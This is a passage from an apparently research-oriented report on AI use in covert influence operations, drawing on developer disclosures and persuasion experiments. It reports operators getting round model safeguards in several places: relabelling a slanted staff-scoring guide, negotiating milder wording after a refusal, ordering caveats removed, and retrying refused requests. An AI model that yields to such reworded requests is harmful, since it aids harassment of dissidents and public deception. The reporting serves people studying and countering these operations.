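1. Operations will need fewer people. Buchanan's team expected a model to take over much of the writing, so an operation that adopts AI should produce as much as before with a smaller staff. Evidence that operators adopted AI and kept their staff, or hired more, would count against this.
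2. New kinds of operators will appear. Individuals and small firms without the money or language skills for a campaign should start running them. If nearly all the disclosed cases came from state bodies and contractors that were already doing this work before ChatGPT, the prediction would be wrong.
3. Copied text will stop giving operations away. Goldstein and colleagues expected models to produce differently worded posts. Investigators would disprove this by continuing to find AI-assisted networks through identical or nearly identical wording.
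4. Operators will use AI to hold personal conversations with their targets, as the 2023 forecast and Google DeepMind's threshold both suggest. Developers' logs full of posts and articles, with hardly any sustained exchanges, would be evidence against it.
5. AI agents will run whole campaigns with less than 10% human oversight, as in Anthropic's Tier 2. This fails if, in case after case, people are still choosing the targets, approving the posts and replacing the banned accounts.
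6. Operations that use AI will reach more people. They should score higher on the Breakout Scale than operations did before AI, and scores that stay mostly in Categories One and Two would contradict this.

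## Planning, targeting and office work

Predictions that AI will let influence operations run with fewer people usually focus on replacing writers. Disclosure reports show that operators also give AI models a good deal of the work done by managers, analysts and clerks. The models help plan campaigns, file progress reports, assess staff and compile files on people the operators want to attack or win over.

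Operators give a model doctrine, a standing statement of what the operation is for and which words it uses, which they write once and reuse. They also supply the day's topics and talking points, and raw material such as press articles, lists of names or a colleague's work. The model translates, summarises, sorts or scores this material, or fits it to a template. The finished document may be for a superior, an employee or a client.

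The table gives four examples. Two come from OpenAI's February 2026 report, one from OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025), and one from Anthropic's work on Chinese surveillance.

| Operation | What went in | What the model did | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone", which defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Instructions in Russian on how much to post each day | Translated them into English | Orders, apparently for a colleague in Pakistan |
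| Rybar, the Russian network | A proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa | Edited it | A plan for covert work; the dearest of the group's projects would cost up to $600,000 a year |
| "Sneer Review", a Chinese-origin network | An account of how the operators had set up and run the network | Drafted a review | An internal performance review |
| A probable Chinese government contractor | 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day | Scored them for political sensitivity and replaced unwelcome terms | Briefings for officials, some recommending enforcement |

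OpenAI could check the performance review against what the network did in public. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) quotes OpenAI's finding that the accounts' behaviour "closely mirrored the procedures described in this review". The Rybar proposals are harder to judge, because OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched them.

### China's "cyber special operations"

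The user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT polish status reports on work the user called "cyber special operations". In one draft, the user put the number of operators in their province at 300, and in others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere in China. The operators worked on domestic networks such as Weibo and WeChat and on more than 300 foreign platforms. By the user's count, they had published millions of posts on the domestic networks and tens of thousands on the foreign platforms.

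The reports mentioned more than 100 tactics, grouped under themes such as amplifying or suppressing content, attacking critics' legitimacy and putting them under psychological pressure. Some of this was propaganda for a general audience, but much of the effort went into harassing particular people. The user reported that more than 50 fake accounts had posted hostile comments about one pro-Taiwan account on X, while operators filed false complaints against its owner and sent terrorist images by private message.

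Operators also claimed to have filed thousands of complaints against Hui Bo, the dissident they apparently impersonated on Bluesky, and to have set up dozens of lookalike accounts on X. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints, but when it checked in November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account and a search for his name brought up impostors first. The user also described a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI found the same phrase in the logo of a site it had tied to Spamouflage in May 2024.

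Some of the harassment took place offline. The user wrote that plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of one critic's relatives, then photographed the posters and circulated the pictures as if the posters were genuine. Officers might also make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. In another report, the user quoted a security official as saying that operators had forged American county court documents to get a platform to remove content. The operators did not complete the attempt, but the official thought it showed potential.

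According to the user, some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether. OpenAI warned against taking such claims lightly, though the X accounts of Hui and two other targets were still active at the end of November.

ChatGPT did clerical work, editing the reports, and the posts that OpenAI traced did not appear to come from its models. The reports described systematic use of AI elsewhere in the operations, mostly on locally run models, for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. Hundreds of people still worked on the operations.

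### Hiring and firing at a radio station

Radio Lengo Songo broadcasts from Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, set it up in 2017. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, took control of Wagner's influence branch, known as Politology, at the end of 2023. Anthropic linked the Russian speaker it banned to Politology and thinks this person was the branch's local media coordinator.

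Politology had a large office operation well before this. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026) describes 1,431 pages of leaked files from 2023 and 2024, including strategic plans, staff biographies, expense accounts and campaign reports. By May 2024 the network had 98 operatives, and a unit of 34 analysts in St Petersburg was monitoring 15 countries. In *Manufacturing enemies* (2026), All Eyes on Wagner found a budget of $1,525,105 for influence work in the Central African Republic alone between January and October 2024.

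In Bangui, the operator supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into briefings, contracts, scripts, graphics and posts. The contracts required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". Claude also wrote job descriptions, a scoring guide for articles and a three-strike dismissal procedure. When the operator had it score the staff's articles to decide whom to fire, Claude pointed out that the scoring had a political slant. The operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using them.

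The same account regularly updated its files on opposition politicians. It drafted talking points for the Russian House, a cultural centre that also serves as a political hub, and forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents. Anthropic noticed that the operator reused templates and standing instructions, and concluded that most of the planning had happened before anyone used Claude.

Claude did refuse the operator's request to name real people as militants, which was meant to provoke the security forces into acting against them. An earlier case shows the harm such a story could do. In May 2024 the station ran a photograph of Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant to an American aid organisation, under a headline calling him an American spy. According to All Eyes on Wagner, armed Wagner men had taken him from a guest house, and he says his captors beat him and handcuffed his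 wrist to his ankle for two days. A court sentenced him to ten years in October 2025, but he was free by April 2026, on humanitarian grounds.

In *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), All Eyes on Wagner published invoices for one ChatGPT and one Claude subscription, at a little over €20 a month, and traced them to the man it identifies as Politology's media manager in the country. OpenAI matched the invoices to a group of accounts that had mostly translated and summarised press reviews, and suspended the accounts. Anthropic does not name the operator it banned, but its report describes someone in the same job.

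### Three Iranian institutions

The Iranian users whom Anthropic banned worked in or for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (under the culture ministry), the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi province, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. All three organizations tied their campaigns to "explanatory jihad", a state doctrine that treats producing propaganda as a religious and strategic duty. The doctrine's language appeared in their sessions with Claude and in their planning documents.

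At the culture organisation, Claude helped write planning papers for ministers. One described a nine-part portfolio of foreign influence work, and others covered organising the Supreme Leader's funeral. The user wanted Iran's cultural attachés to stay behind the scenes, "not to be the narrator, but the director" of the stories they spread.

The provincial office ran what it called a cognitive warfare command room from a seminary in Mashhad. Its "Manjanegh" (Catapult) project employed dozens of activists in several provinces, who reissued the security services' public bulletins under personas with no visible link to those services. The network also paid to have the material amplified on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

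Anthropic traced the third account to a director-level official at the observatory. This user had Claude write in the voice of a spokesman for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The operation also attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including RAND and Brookings, during Iran's 2026 war with the United States and Israel.

Across the three accounts, Claude produced operating manuals, persona systems, schedules for amplifying posts, and databases of targets that named international officials and Iranian opposition figures. It worked in six languages, and the planners hoped to expand to 20. Anthropic found some of the content circulating on channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards, but much of what it recovered dealt with organising a campaign.

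### One operator, five lines of work

In the Emirati case, one operator used Claude to run a persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform. In hundreds of sessions, a master file gave the persona the same mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood (an Islamist movement founded in Egypt) worldwide. The file also named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended recipients of the work.

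Much of the activity concerned Sudan, where the army has been fighting a paramilitary force, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. According to Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026), UN experts and others have accused the Emirates of supporting the paramilitaries, which the Emirates deny.

Anthropic describes five connected lines of work:

- The operator built and funded a network of about 300 fake "influencer" accounts. Internal reports called the network's apparent independence its "greatest strategic asset".
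- A front organisation copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human rights reports that the state had written.
- Claude drafted testimony for two people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council, presented as the words of independent local witnesses. The operator made sure that neither speech mentioned the Emirates.
- The operator compiled detailed personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists.
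- Other dossiers covered UN Special Rapporteurs, the independent experts who investigate human rights for the UN, who had criticised the Emirates' conduct in Sudan.

As with the testimony, Anthropic could not confirm that the dossiers reached their intended recipients. It placed the operation in Category Three because of its activity on several social media platforms.

Chinese security bodies used Claude to make similar files, but for surveillance. In one case, an operator compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist groups, Taiwanese Presbyterians and Falun Gong. Each followed a template with a space for the target's "grab handles", meaning weaknesses that officials could exploit. A local state security bureau turned its routine into a manual, which included a prompt telling Claude to play an intelligence analyst serving the state.

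### What the office work saves, and what it gives away

Anthropic writes that manuals, target databases and staff scoring "would otherwise need a staffed program office". The Emirati case is good evidence for this, since one person kept five lines of work going. Even in that case, the comparison with an office is hypothetical, because nobody measured how long the tasks would have taken without a model.

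The clearest claim of a staff cut concerns the Chinese unit that compiled files on religious groups. Anthropic says the unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic's detailed account of the case does not give the earlier headcount, so the size of the cut is unclear.

Other operations that used AI had large staffs. China's cyber special operations had hundreds of operators, and the Mashhad command room had dozens of activists. These cases are more consistent with the 2021 forecast of higher output from the same staff than with the idea of a shrinking workforce. But none of them includes staff numbers from before and after the operators adopted AI, so they cannot show which is right.

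The small savings are another reason for doubt. Peruchon and Layan describe Ephrem Yalike, a Central African journalist whom the Russians paid $50 each for three articles, a total of more than he usually earned in a month. Replacing him with a €20 AI subscription would save very little compared with the more than $300,000 a month the network often spent on getting articles into the media. A model that drafts contracts and press summaries saves a coordinator time, but the network would still have to pay newspapers.

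Operators have to weigh these savings against the risk of exposure. To match a tweet to an operation, investigators need to compare it with other accounts, dates and copied phrases. But a staff contract or doctrine file can reveal who employs the operator, who receives the work and what it is for. Journalists learned these details about Politology only because someone leaked its files, which a consortium then spent weeks checking. An operator who asks a hosted model to edit the same kind of document gives the developer a copy.

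Politology's staff, like other operators, exaggerated in their reports. Peruchon and Layan found that the staff took credit for other people's achievements and glossed over their own failures. But they had less reason to invent the name of the office that ordered a campaign than to exaggerate its success.

Operators can avoid this exposure by switching to an open-weight model. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen some users switch after bans or refusals became too much trouble. Mali's government, for example, runs a surveillance platform locally on other models, although a consultant designed it with Claude. Office work probably suits this switch because a smaller model can polish a monthly report.

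### Refusals and second attempts

The models refused some of these requests, usually when a document named a victim or stated its purpose openly. In the Malaysian case, Anthropic says Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation. The Turkish company's staff negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same result. A Chinese user who was refused a weekly "stability maintenance" report tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. In another Chinese case, Claude complied across many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards had not worked consistently.

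Some refusals helped more than others. Relabelling the scoring guide in Bangui did not hinder the operator, since the staff faced the same political test as before. The refusal to name supposed militants changed what the operator could publish, because stories with anonymous sources do not identify people for soldiers to arrest. In the Takaichi case, the refusal only kept OpenAI's model out of a campaign that seems to have gone ahead anyway.

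Many requests contained no grounds for refusal. A real radio station, for example, might ask for the same press summary in the same words. All Eyes on Wagner points out that summarising the news, translating articles and writing ordinary copy would not immediately trigger safeguards, even though together they can greatly speed up a campaign.

### Measuring help with organisation

Laboratory work has focused on what the public would see. Anthropic's simulated campaign comes closest to testing office work because it includes planning. But the model runs the whole campaign itself, so the simulation leaves out tasks such as scoring employees, preparing a plan for a minister or translating instructions for a colleague in another country. Anthropic's thresholds are also based on how much of a campaign's infrastructure a model can automate, so they would miss an operation where people do nearly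 everything and a model makes each of them somewhat faster.

Researchers could measure that kind of uplift by giving two groups of experienced campaign staff the same brief and letting only one group use a model. Each group would write a plan, staff instructions and a file on a fictional official. Assessors who did not know which group had written which documents could compare their quality, and the researchers could compare the hours spent. The result would depend on who took part. The Iranian planners already had a doctrine and institutions behind them, while someone working alone might gain far more from a model that could supply the missing structure.

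## Writing, rewriting and translating text

Forecasters in 2021 and 2023 expected language models to take over much of the writing that influence operations produce for the public, and in many disclosed cases they have. A model may invent a story from a short request, or it may only polish sentences whose argument the operator has already decided.

### From source to post

An operator usually starts with source material, such as a newspaper article, a press release or a list of talking points, and instructs the model to turn it into a draft with a particular slant, length and format. The next step is localisation, which includes translation and smaller changes that make the text sound as though a local wrote it, such as using Argentine rather than European Spanish. Operators then clean up the text, often removing signs that an AI wrote it, before a person or a program posts it.

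The Russian-origin group known as "Stop News" used ChatGPT to help make French-language videos about Africa. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an operator would paste in a long Russian text and ask for a video script, then a French translation, then a description and hashtags that would do well in searches. A caption in one video praising Russia's Africa Corps had "ces" where correct French needed "ses". ChatGPT's translation did not contain the mistake. OpenAI thinks someone transcribed the caption from the audio and nobody with good French checked it.

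Operators ask for four kinds of text. For new writing, they give the model a topic and a slant and let it supply the rest, as the operator in Gaibandha did when ordering batches of invented news stories. A rewrite starts from a real article, keeps most of the facts and changes the emphasis, so a fact-checker may find little in it that is plainly false. A translation gives the same content to readers of another language. A comment batch is dozens of short posts that make the same point in different words.

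### Seventy invented newsrooms

The French advertising agency LKM used Claude both to write original articles for its fake news sites and to rewrite the work of real journalists. Anthropic counted at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, aimed mainly at the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. That averages about 127 articles for each of the roughly 70 sites, which a small local paper could produce, though not in 20 languages.

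Every request specified the same format, with exact character limits and three or four links to other articles on the site, so software could publish the result without manual editing. According to Anthropic, the operators designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings.

The operators had Claude rewrite the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. They also added political angles to stories that had none and moved stories into unrelated countries without the context needed to understand them. The Democratic Republic of Congo was the subject of 318 articles, under 4% of the total, but these typically took its government's side on mineral deals and on its conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic suspects that one or more clients had an interest in that conflict. If so, many of the other articles may have served mainly to make the sites look like ordinary newspapers.

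On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for different regions. The 2023 forecast was that language models would make this kind of telltale repetition rarer. A model can easily word every article differently, but the operator has to ask for it.

The Turkish company that sold its services for use in Malaysia ran a similar rewriting system. Its software collected real Malaysian reporting and had Claude rewrite it several times. A site called "Malaysia Pulse" then published the results under invented bylines. The site also ran articles from state-aligned outlets such as China's Xinhua and Russia's Sputnik without crediting them, so readers would have taken the articles for local journalism.

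### Writing for outlets that already have an audience

The four people who used Claude to write for Russian state media could publish through existing outlets instead of inventing their own. One of them, the former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, gave Claude Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and opposition social media posts, and Claude turned them into articles in Russian. These appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the news agency RIA Novosti, and other outlets repeated them. The same person spread false claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025.

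A contractor had Claude turn material from Telegram channels into Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's Spanish service and a supposedly independent Telegram channel. An employee of a state-owned outlet used Claude to produce on-screen tickers, captions, headlines and voiceover scripts from material by Russian newswires, the Defence Ministry and the SVR intelligence service. Anthropic confirmed that at least one of these items went on air. It also found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's text exactly.

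Claude sometimes marked claims as unverified. One operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed, whereas a real newsroom would check the claims.

Anthropic says the four reached a scale of production that would normally need a team of trained editorial staff. This is a judgement, because Anthropic had no figures for what they produced before they used Claude. Each outlet already had professional editors, and Claude did the work of a sub-editor, who cuts and polishes copy before publication. Each also already had an audience, although one of the Telegram posts that Anthropic matched had only about 2,000 views.

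### Fifty tweets at a time

The Kenyan operator chose the topic, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into 50 posts of a set length that were meant to sound like ordinary people posting spontaneously. Many of the posts credited the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, with stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election, and targeted the politicians Rigathi Gachagua and Uhuru Kenyatta, a former president. The operator often came with 50 topics and tweets already drafted and asked Claude to make them sound more human.

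Anthropic concluded that Claude mainly helped this operator post more and appear authentic, since the political message was settled before the operator used Claude. The posts never spread beyond fake accounts and local influencers on one platform, and Anthropic put the operation in Category One of the Breakout Scale.

According to OpenAI, Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines, used ChatGPT to analyse social media posts about Philippine politics, suggest themes for replies, and write large numbers of comments in English and Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. Most comments were no longer than ten words, and they typically praised President Marcos or criticised the vice-president, Sara Duterte. OpenAI estimated that the company posted at least thousands of them on TikTok and Facebook.

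The company wrote in its prompts that it wanted to flood Facebook comment sections. It generated several hundred of the roughly 23,000 comments under one news report from the broadcaster ABS-CBN, a few per cent at most. None of the comments that OpenAI found got more than single-digit replies, likes or shares.

Batches like these save less labour than the totals suggest. One person typing a ten-word comment every 20 seconds could write a thousand in under six hours. Posting them from accounts that look real takes much longer.

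Some batches also include both sides of an argument. In October 2025, OpenAI described a network, probably Chinese, that generated large sets of Cantonese comments attacking Hong Kong democrats such as Jimmy Lai. One operator posted an attack from one account and then generated a reply defending the democrats, which appeared from another account. OpenAI called this unusual. The operator may have been trying to make an empty thread look like a debate.

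### A Russian guru in Argentine Spanish

"Trolling Stone", the operation that defended the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev after his arrest in Argentina, relied on translation at nearly every step. OpenAI traced its ChatGPT accounts to Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and found further activity that probably came from Argentina and Kazakhstan. The user in Pakistan, who had links to a for-hire business, wrote prompts in English, and the others mostly wrote in Russian, but all of them produced content for Argentinians.

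The operation generated articles of three or four paragraphs on general Argentine news and put them on Facebook pages that posed as local outlets. The pages also ran articles about the Rudnev case, translated from Russian into Argentine Spanish. Other accounts in the operation generated comments on the articles, so it supplied the apparent public reaction as well as the news.

The operators also targeted the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*, which had called Rudnev an "extravagant guru". They complained about its journalism in comments on its Facebook and Instagram posts about music. One such comment, under a post about the musician Santiago Motorizado, got the reply "eh????". Some comments linked to an article that supposedly refuted the magazine, under the byline of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist. A Russian-speaking user had edited that article with ChatGPT the day before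 it was published.

The Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers, and their posts drew single-digit reactions. But regional news outlets in Argentina apparently published some of the operation's articles, so OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Four. OpenAI could not find out how the articles got there. Readers of those outlets would have seen nothing foreign in the text, but Facebook's settings showed that a page called "El Horizonte", which claimed an editorial address in Argentina, had managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan.

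### What translation changes

Operators who could not write a language once had to hire someone who could or publish bad prose. AI translation removes that constraint, and operators have used it to reach audiences they had not targeted before. In early 2025, OpenAI banned accounts behind a campaign that placed Spanish-language articles critical of the United States on Latin American news sites, some as sponsored content. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) quoted Ben Nimmo as saying that, as far as OpenAI knew, nobody had previously caught a Chinese operation translating long articles into Spanish and publishing them in the region.

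Other operators have targeted readers in several countries at once. One of the probably Chinese groups in OpenAI's June 2026 report wrote its prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in English, Italian, Japanese and the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan.

Translation also helps the operators talk to one another. Users who appeared to be Russian wrote German posts about Germany's 2025 election for a Telegram channel that claimed to be local news. They also asked ChatGPT to translate short messages into German. OpenAI reported that some of these messages seemed to arrange posting times and others mentioned payments. In "Trolling Stone", a Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate orders into English, apparently for a colleague in Pakistan. An operation can therefore hire people in countries where nobody on its staff speaks the language.

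For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, journalists, officials and political consultants, around the two countries' 2024 elections. The interviewees had expected a flood of deceptive fake videos but saw relatively few. One of the more useful things AI did for propagandists was help them communicate across languages. Taiwanese fact-checkers had long spotted mainland operations by mistakes in converting Simplified to Traditional characters, which AI helps operators avoid.

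Fluent translation can also look suspicious. Ethan Tu, founder of Taiwan AI Labs, told the interviewers about accounts that argued with each other on a Taiwanese forum and, at the same time, in English in the United States. He doubted that real Taiwanese people could have translated so well and so quickly.

Weaker translations still show signs of translation. The supposed Israeli institute's website called Germany's traffic-light coalition "the Svetofor coalition", using the Slavic word for a traffic light. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi began with a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont" in unidiomatic Japanese. By November 2025 the accounts were also using a more natural version, which OpenAI took to be an update by the same operators.

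Better models will make literal translations like these rarer, but they cannot correct text that nobody gives them. The English version of a website for a supposed Turkish consultancy still had the Chinese characters for "contact us" in a drop-down menu. OpenAI found no other Chinese on the site.

Whatever a translation hides from readers, the developer of a hosted model still has the prompt in the operator's own language.

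### Testing propaganda on readers

The disclosure reports show that operators can produce text in quantity, and researchers have run experiments to test whether such text persuades anyone. In the best known, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six short articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run by the Russian or Iranian state. They gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from each article, along with three propaganda articles on unrelated topics as models of style, and had it write three new versions of each of the six.

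In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults about six topics. They summed up the main point of the articles on each topic in one sentence, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US border with Mexico. Each participant rated four of the claims without reading any articles about them, to provide a baseline. The participant then read articles on the other two topics, some written by human propagandists and some by GPT-3, and rated those claims too.

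| What participants had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The real propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all of them | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, leaving out two that failed to make the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, after a person improved the prompt | 46.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles on each topic, with the improved prompt | 52.7% |

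GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for the real propaganda. The difference was no longer statistically significant when a person either removed the two of 18 articles that missed the point or rewrote the prompt in better English.

The last row of the table overstates what a propagandist could easily achieve, because the researchers picked the best article on each topic after seeing which one persuaded the most participants. A propagandist would have to guess which article was best or pay for a similar survey.

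The human-written articles were also a weak baseline, since they contained typos and grammatical errors. Only 38.7% of participants found them trustworthy, and GPT-3's articles scored at least as well on that question and on whether the author seemed to be a native speaker. This fits the disclosed cases, where the people who gain most from a model are often writing in a foreign language.

Goldstein and colleagues thought their estimates might be too low, because newer models write better and propagandists can show people more than one article. This is reasonable when comparing AI with human writers, and later work supports it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews such experiments and concludes that AI-written content can influence people at least as well as non-experts can, and that in static text it can match human experts.

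### A Russian site before and after AI

Wack and colleagues studied DC Weekly, a propaganda site that changed its methods while it was operating. The site posed as a Washington news outlet with invented journalists. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation. The Clemson group had already collected a nearly complete record of its posts, and they analysed the 22,889 articles it published between April and November of that year.

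Until 20 September 2023 the site's operators copied articles word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and from RT, and replaced the source's name with their own. From that date the articles had new wording, but their facts, quotations and pictures still came from other outlets, now mainly Fox News and Russian state media. The change is easy to date because the operators published the model's output without reading it. One article included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views might not be those of Fox News. Others included notes on the slant the operators had requested, or a score for the story's importance. The scores suggest that the operators used the model to help choose articles as well as rewrite them.

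After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The researchers compared the AI period with earlier, busier months, because output had dropped in the two months just before the switch and using those months would have exaggerated the effect. They could not rule out that the operators changed other things at the same time. The operators had been copying text rather than writing it, so saved writing time cannot explain much of the increase. The increase probably came from automating the whole process, from choosing a story to preparing it for publication.

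To measure the breadth of topics, the researchers used a statistical model that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. They then calculated the entropy of every article:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article about topic *i*. An article entirely about one topic scores zero, and the score rises as the text spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 before AI to 0.45 after. With natural logarithms, an article with eleven-twelfths of its text on one topic and the rest on a second scores about 0.29, and one with five-sixths on one topic and one-sixth on another scores 0.45.

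This is weaker evidence of breadth than it appears. The measure averages how mixed each article is, so a site with 28 articles on 28 separate topics would score zero. The change in sources is more convincing. Before they used AI, the operators were largely limited to outlets that already had the slant they wanted. Afterwards they could have the model add the slant to a mainstream report or translate a Russian one.

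The site's subjects also shifted toward guns and crime. Between June and October, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. The increases remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Ukraine and of Israel, which Hamas attacked in October. The researchers could not tell whether the operators wanted more crime stories or the model's scoring happened to favour them.

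Wack and colleagues also tested the articles on 880 American adults, using ten from before the change and ten from after, all about the war in Ukraine. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the author's main point. The older, copied articles did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only ten articles from each period, the test could have missed a modest difference, but it is still good evidence that the operators increased their output without a large loss of persuasiveness.

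### Varied wording and other languages

Neither experiment tested short comments, which operators order in the largest numbers. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) came closer in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*. They had ChatGPT paraphrase messages that many accounts had copied and pasted in two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about Covid-19. The paraphrases' vocabulary was 44% more varied, and they lost little of the meaning. The researchers then showed 1,200 people either the copied posts, the paraphrased ones or unrelated posts.

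People who saw the paraphrased posts estimated that more of the public agreed with the campaign's story than people who saw unrelated posts. The copied posts did not significantly raise these estimates, but the difference between copied and paraphrased posts was not significant either, so the experiment does not show that paraphrasing raises them more than copying. Neither version made participants as a whole significantly more likely to believe the claims, though Republicans who saw the paraphrases moved further towards belief in the exact claim than Democrats did. The clearest advantage of paraphrasing was concealment, because leading AI-text detectors failed to recognise the paraphrases as machine-written.

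*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people in five English-speaking countries could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. Participants were also slightly worse at recognising false tweets written by GPT-3 (scoring 0.89) than those written by humans (0.92).

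Nearly all of this work is in English, and the main experiments used American participants. The operators in the disclosed cases wrote in Argentine Spanish, French, Cantonese, Bengali and Taglish, where a model's prose may be better or worse than it is in English. *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (Stefkovics and Gere, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on the question in 27 European countries. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) tested detection software instead of readers, in six languages including Polish and Russian. The detectors sometimes spotted blatant AI-written persuasion more easily than human-written persuasion, but they consistently did worse when the AI's persuasion was subtle.

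### Readers who have to read

In both the experiments and the disclosed cases, models write propaganda about as good as what operators had before, and they write more of it on more subjects. LKM's articles and DC Weekly's output both fit this pattern.

The laboratory studies resemble the real cases less closely in how much attention readers pay. Goldstein and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks or rushed through the survey, which is sound practice, but people in Nairobi and Buenos Aires could ignore a tweet about electricity prices or a defence of Konstantin Rudnev.

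A rough calculation suggests that a post's reach matters much more than the quality of its writing. If all 2,000 views of the Russian Telegram post came from different people who read it to the end and responded as GPT-3's readers did in the survey, about 380 more people would agree with its claim. Replacing GPT-3 with the human propagandist would add about 80. Replacing the channel with one that had a million readers would add about 190,000. The true figures would be far lower, since many people who follow a Sputnik channel presumably agree with it already, but reach would still have much the larger effect. The seven tweets that a Rybar-linked user generated from a single prompt are consistent with this, because the number of people who saw each one seems to have depended on the account that posted it.

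The surveys also assume that each text is meant to persuade its reader, but much of the text in these cases probably had another purpose. LKM wanted its articles to improve search rankings, and Comm&Sense wanted to fill comment sections. DC Weekly's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. Wack and colleagues describe the site's stories of this kind as carefully crafted fictions. The thousands of other articles mostly served to make the site look like a newspaper, which they could do even if hardly anyone read them.

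## Images, cloned voices and fake video

Most of the pictures, voices and videos in disclosed operations, like DC Weekly's filler articles, are there to make an account or website look real. A smaller number are deepfakes, recordings made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something. Many warnings about AI and elections have been about deepfakes, and American voters saw several before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

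### Mostly cartoons and logos

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the network analysis company Graphika, describes nine operations that used AI, and Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine other influence cases. In 11 of these 18, the investigators mention specific pictures, recordings or forged documents that the operators made with AI. Some operations made several kinds.

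| Kind of media | Operations, out of 18 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logos, cartoons, thumbnails and other illustrations | 5 | Falsos Amigos, a probable Chinese network, apparently used OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to design a news site's logo |
| Narration in a synthetic voice | 3 | Shadow Play, a pro-China network, put AI voiceovers on more than 4,500 video essays |
| Fake or doctored recordings of real people | 2 to 4 | A pro-India campaign on YouTube imitated the voices of Oprah Winfrey and Barack Obama |
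| Profile photos of invented people | 2 | The French agency LKM used them for accounts that commented on its articles |
| Invented newsreaders and spokespeople | 2 | Spamouflage used presenters from a British company's video software |
| Forged documents | 1 | The operator in Bangui forged defence ministry communications |

The row on real people gives a range because two operations spread doctored or fabricated videos about political figures, and the investigators do not say whether those videos imitated anyone.

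Counting operations rather than accounts makes AI-generated profile photos look rarer than they are. LKM alone had more than 250 commenting accounts, many with AI-generated faces. Anthropic also sees less visual material than some other developers because Claude cannot generate images, so its logs may contain the instructions for a picture but not the picture itself. Forgery may need little AI. The operator in Bangui started from original design files, which probably did more to make the documents convincing than anything Claude added.

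The quality of this material was mostly poor. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found stiff presenters, broken text and profile pictures with a watermark still on them. Falsos Amigos rewrote articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN and left its logo on some of the thumbnails. Shadow Play drew 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers across at least 30 YouTube channels, but some of its videos had no comments, and inauthentic accounts probably wrote the comments on others.

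### A newsreader with 1,900 followers

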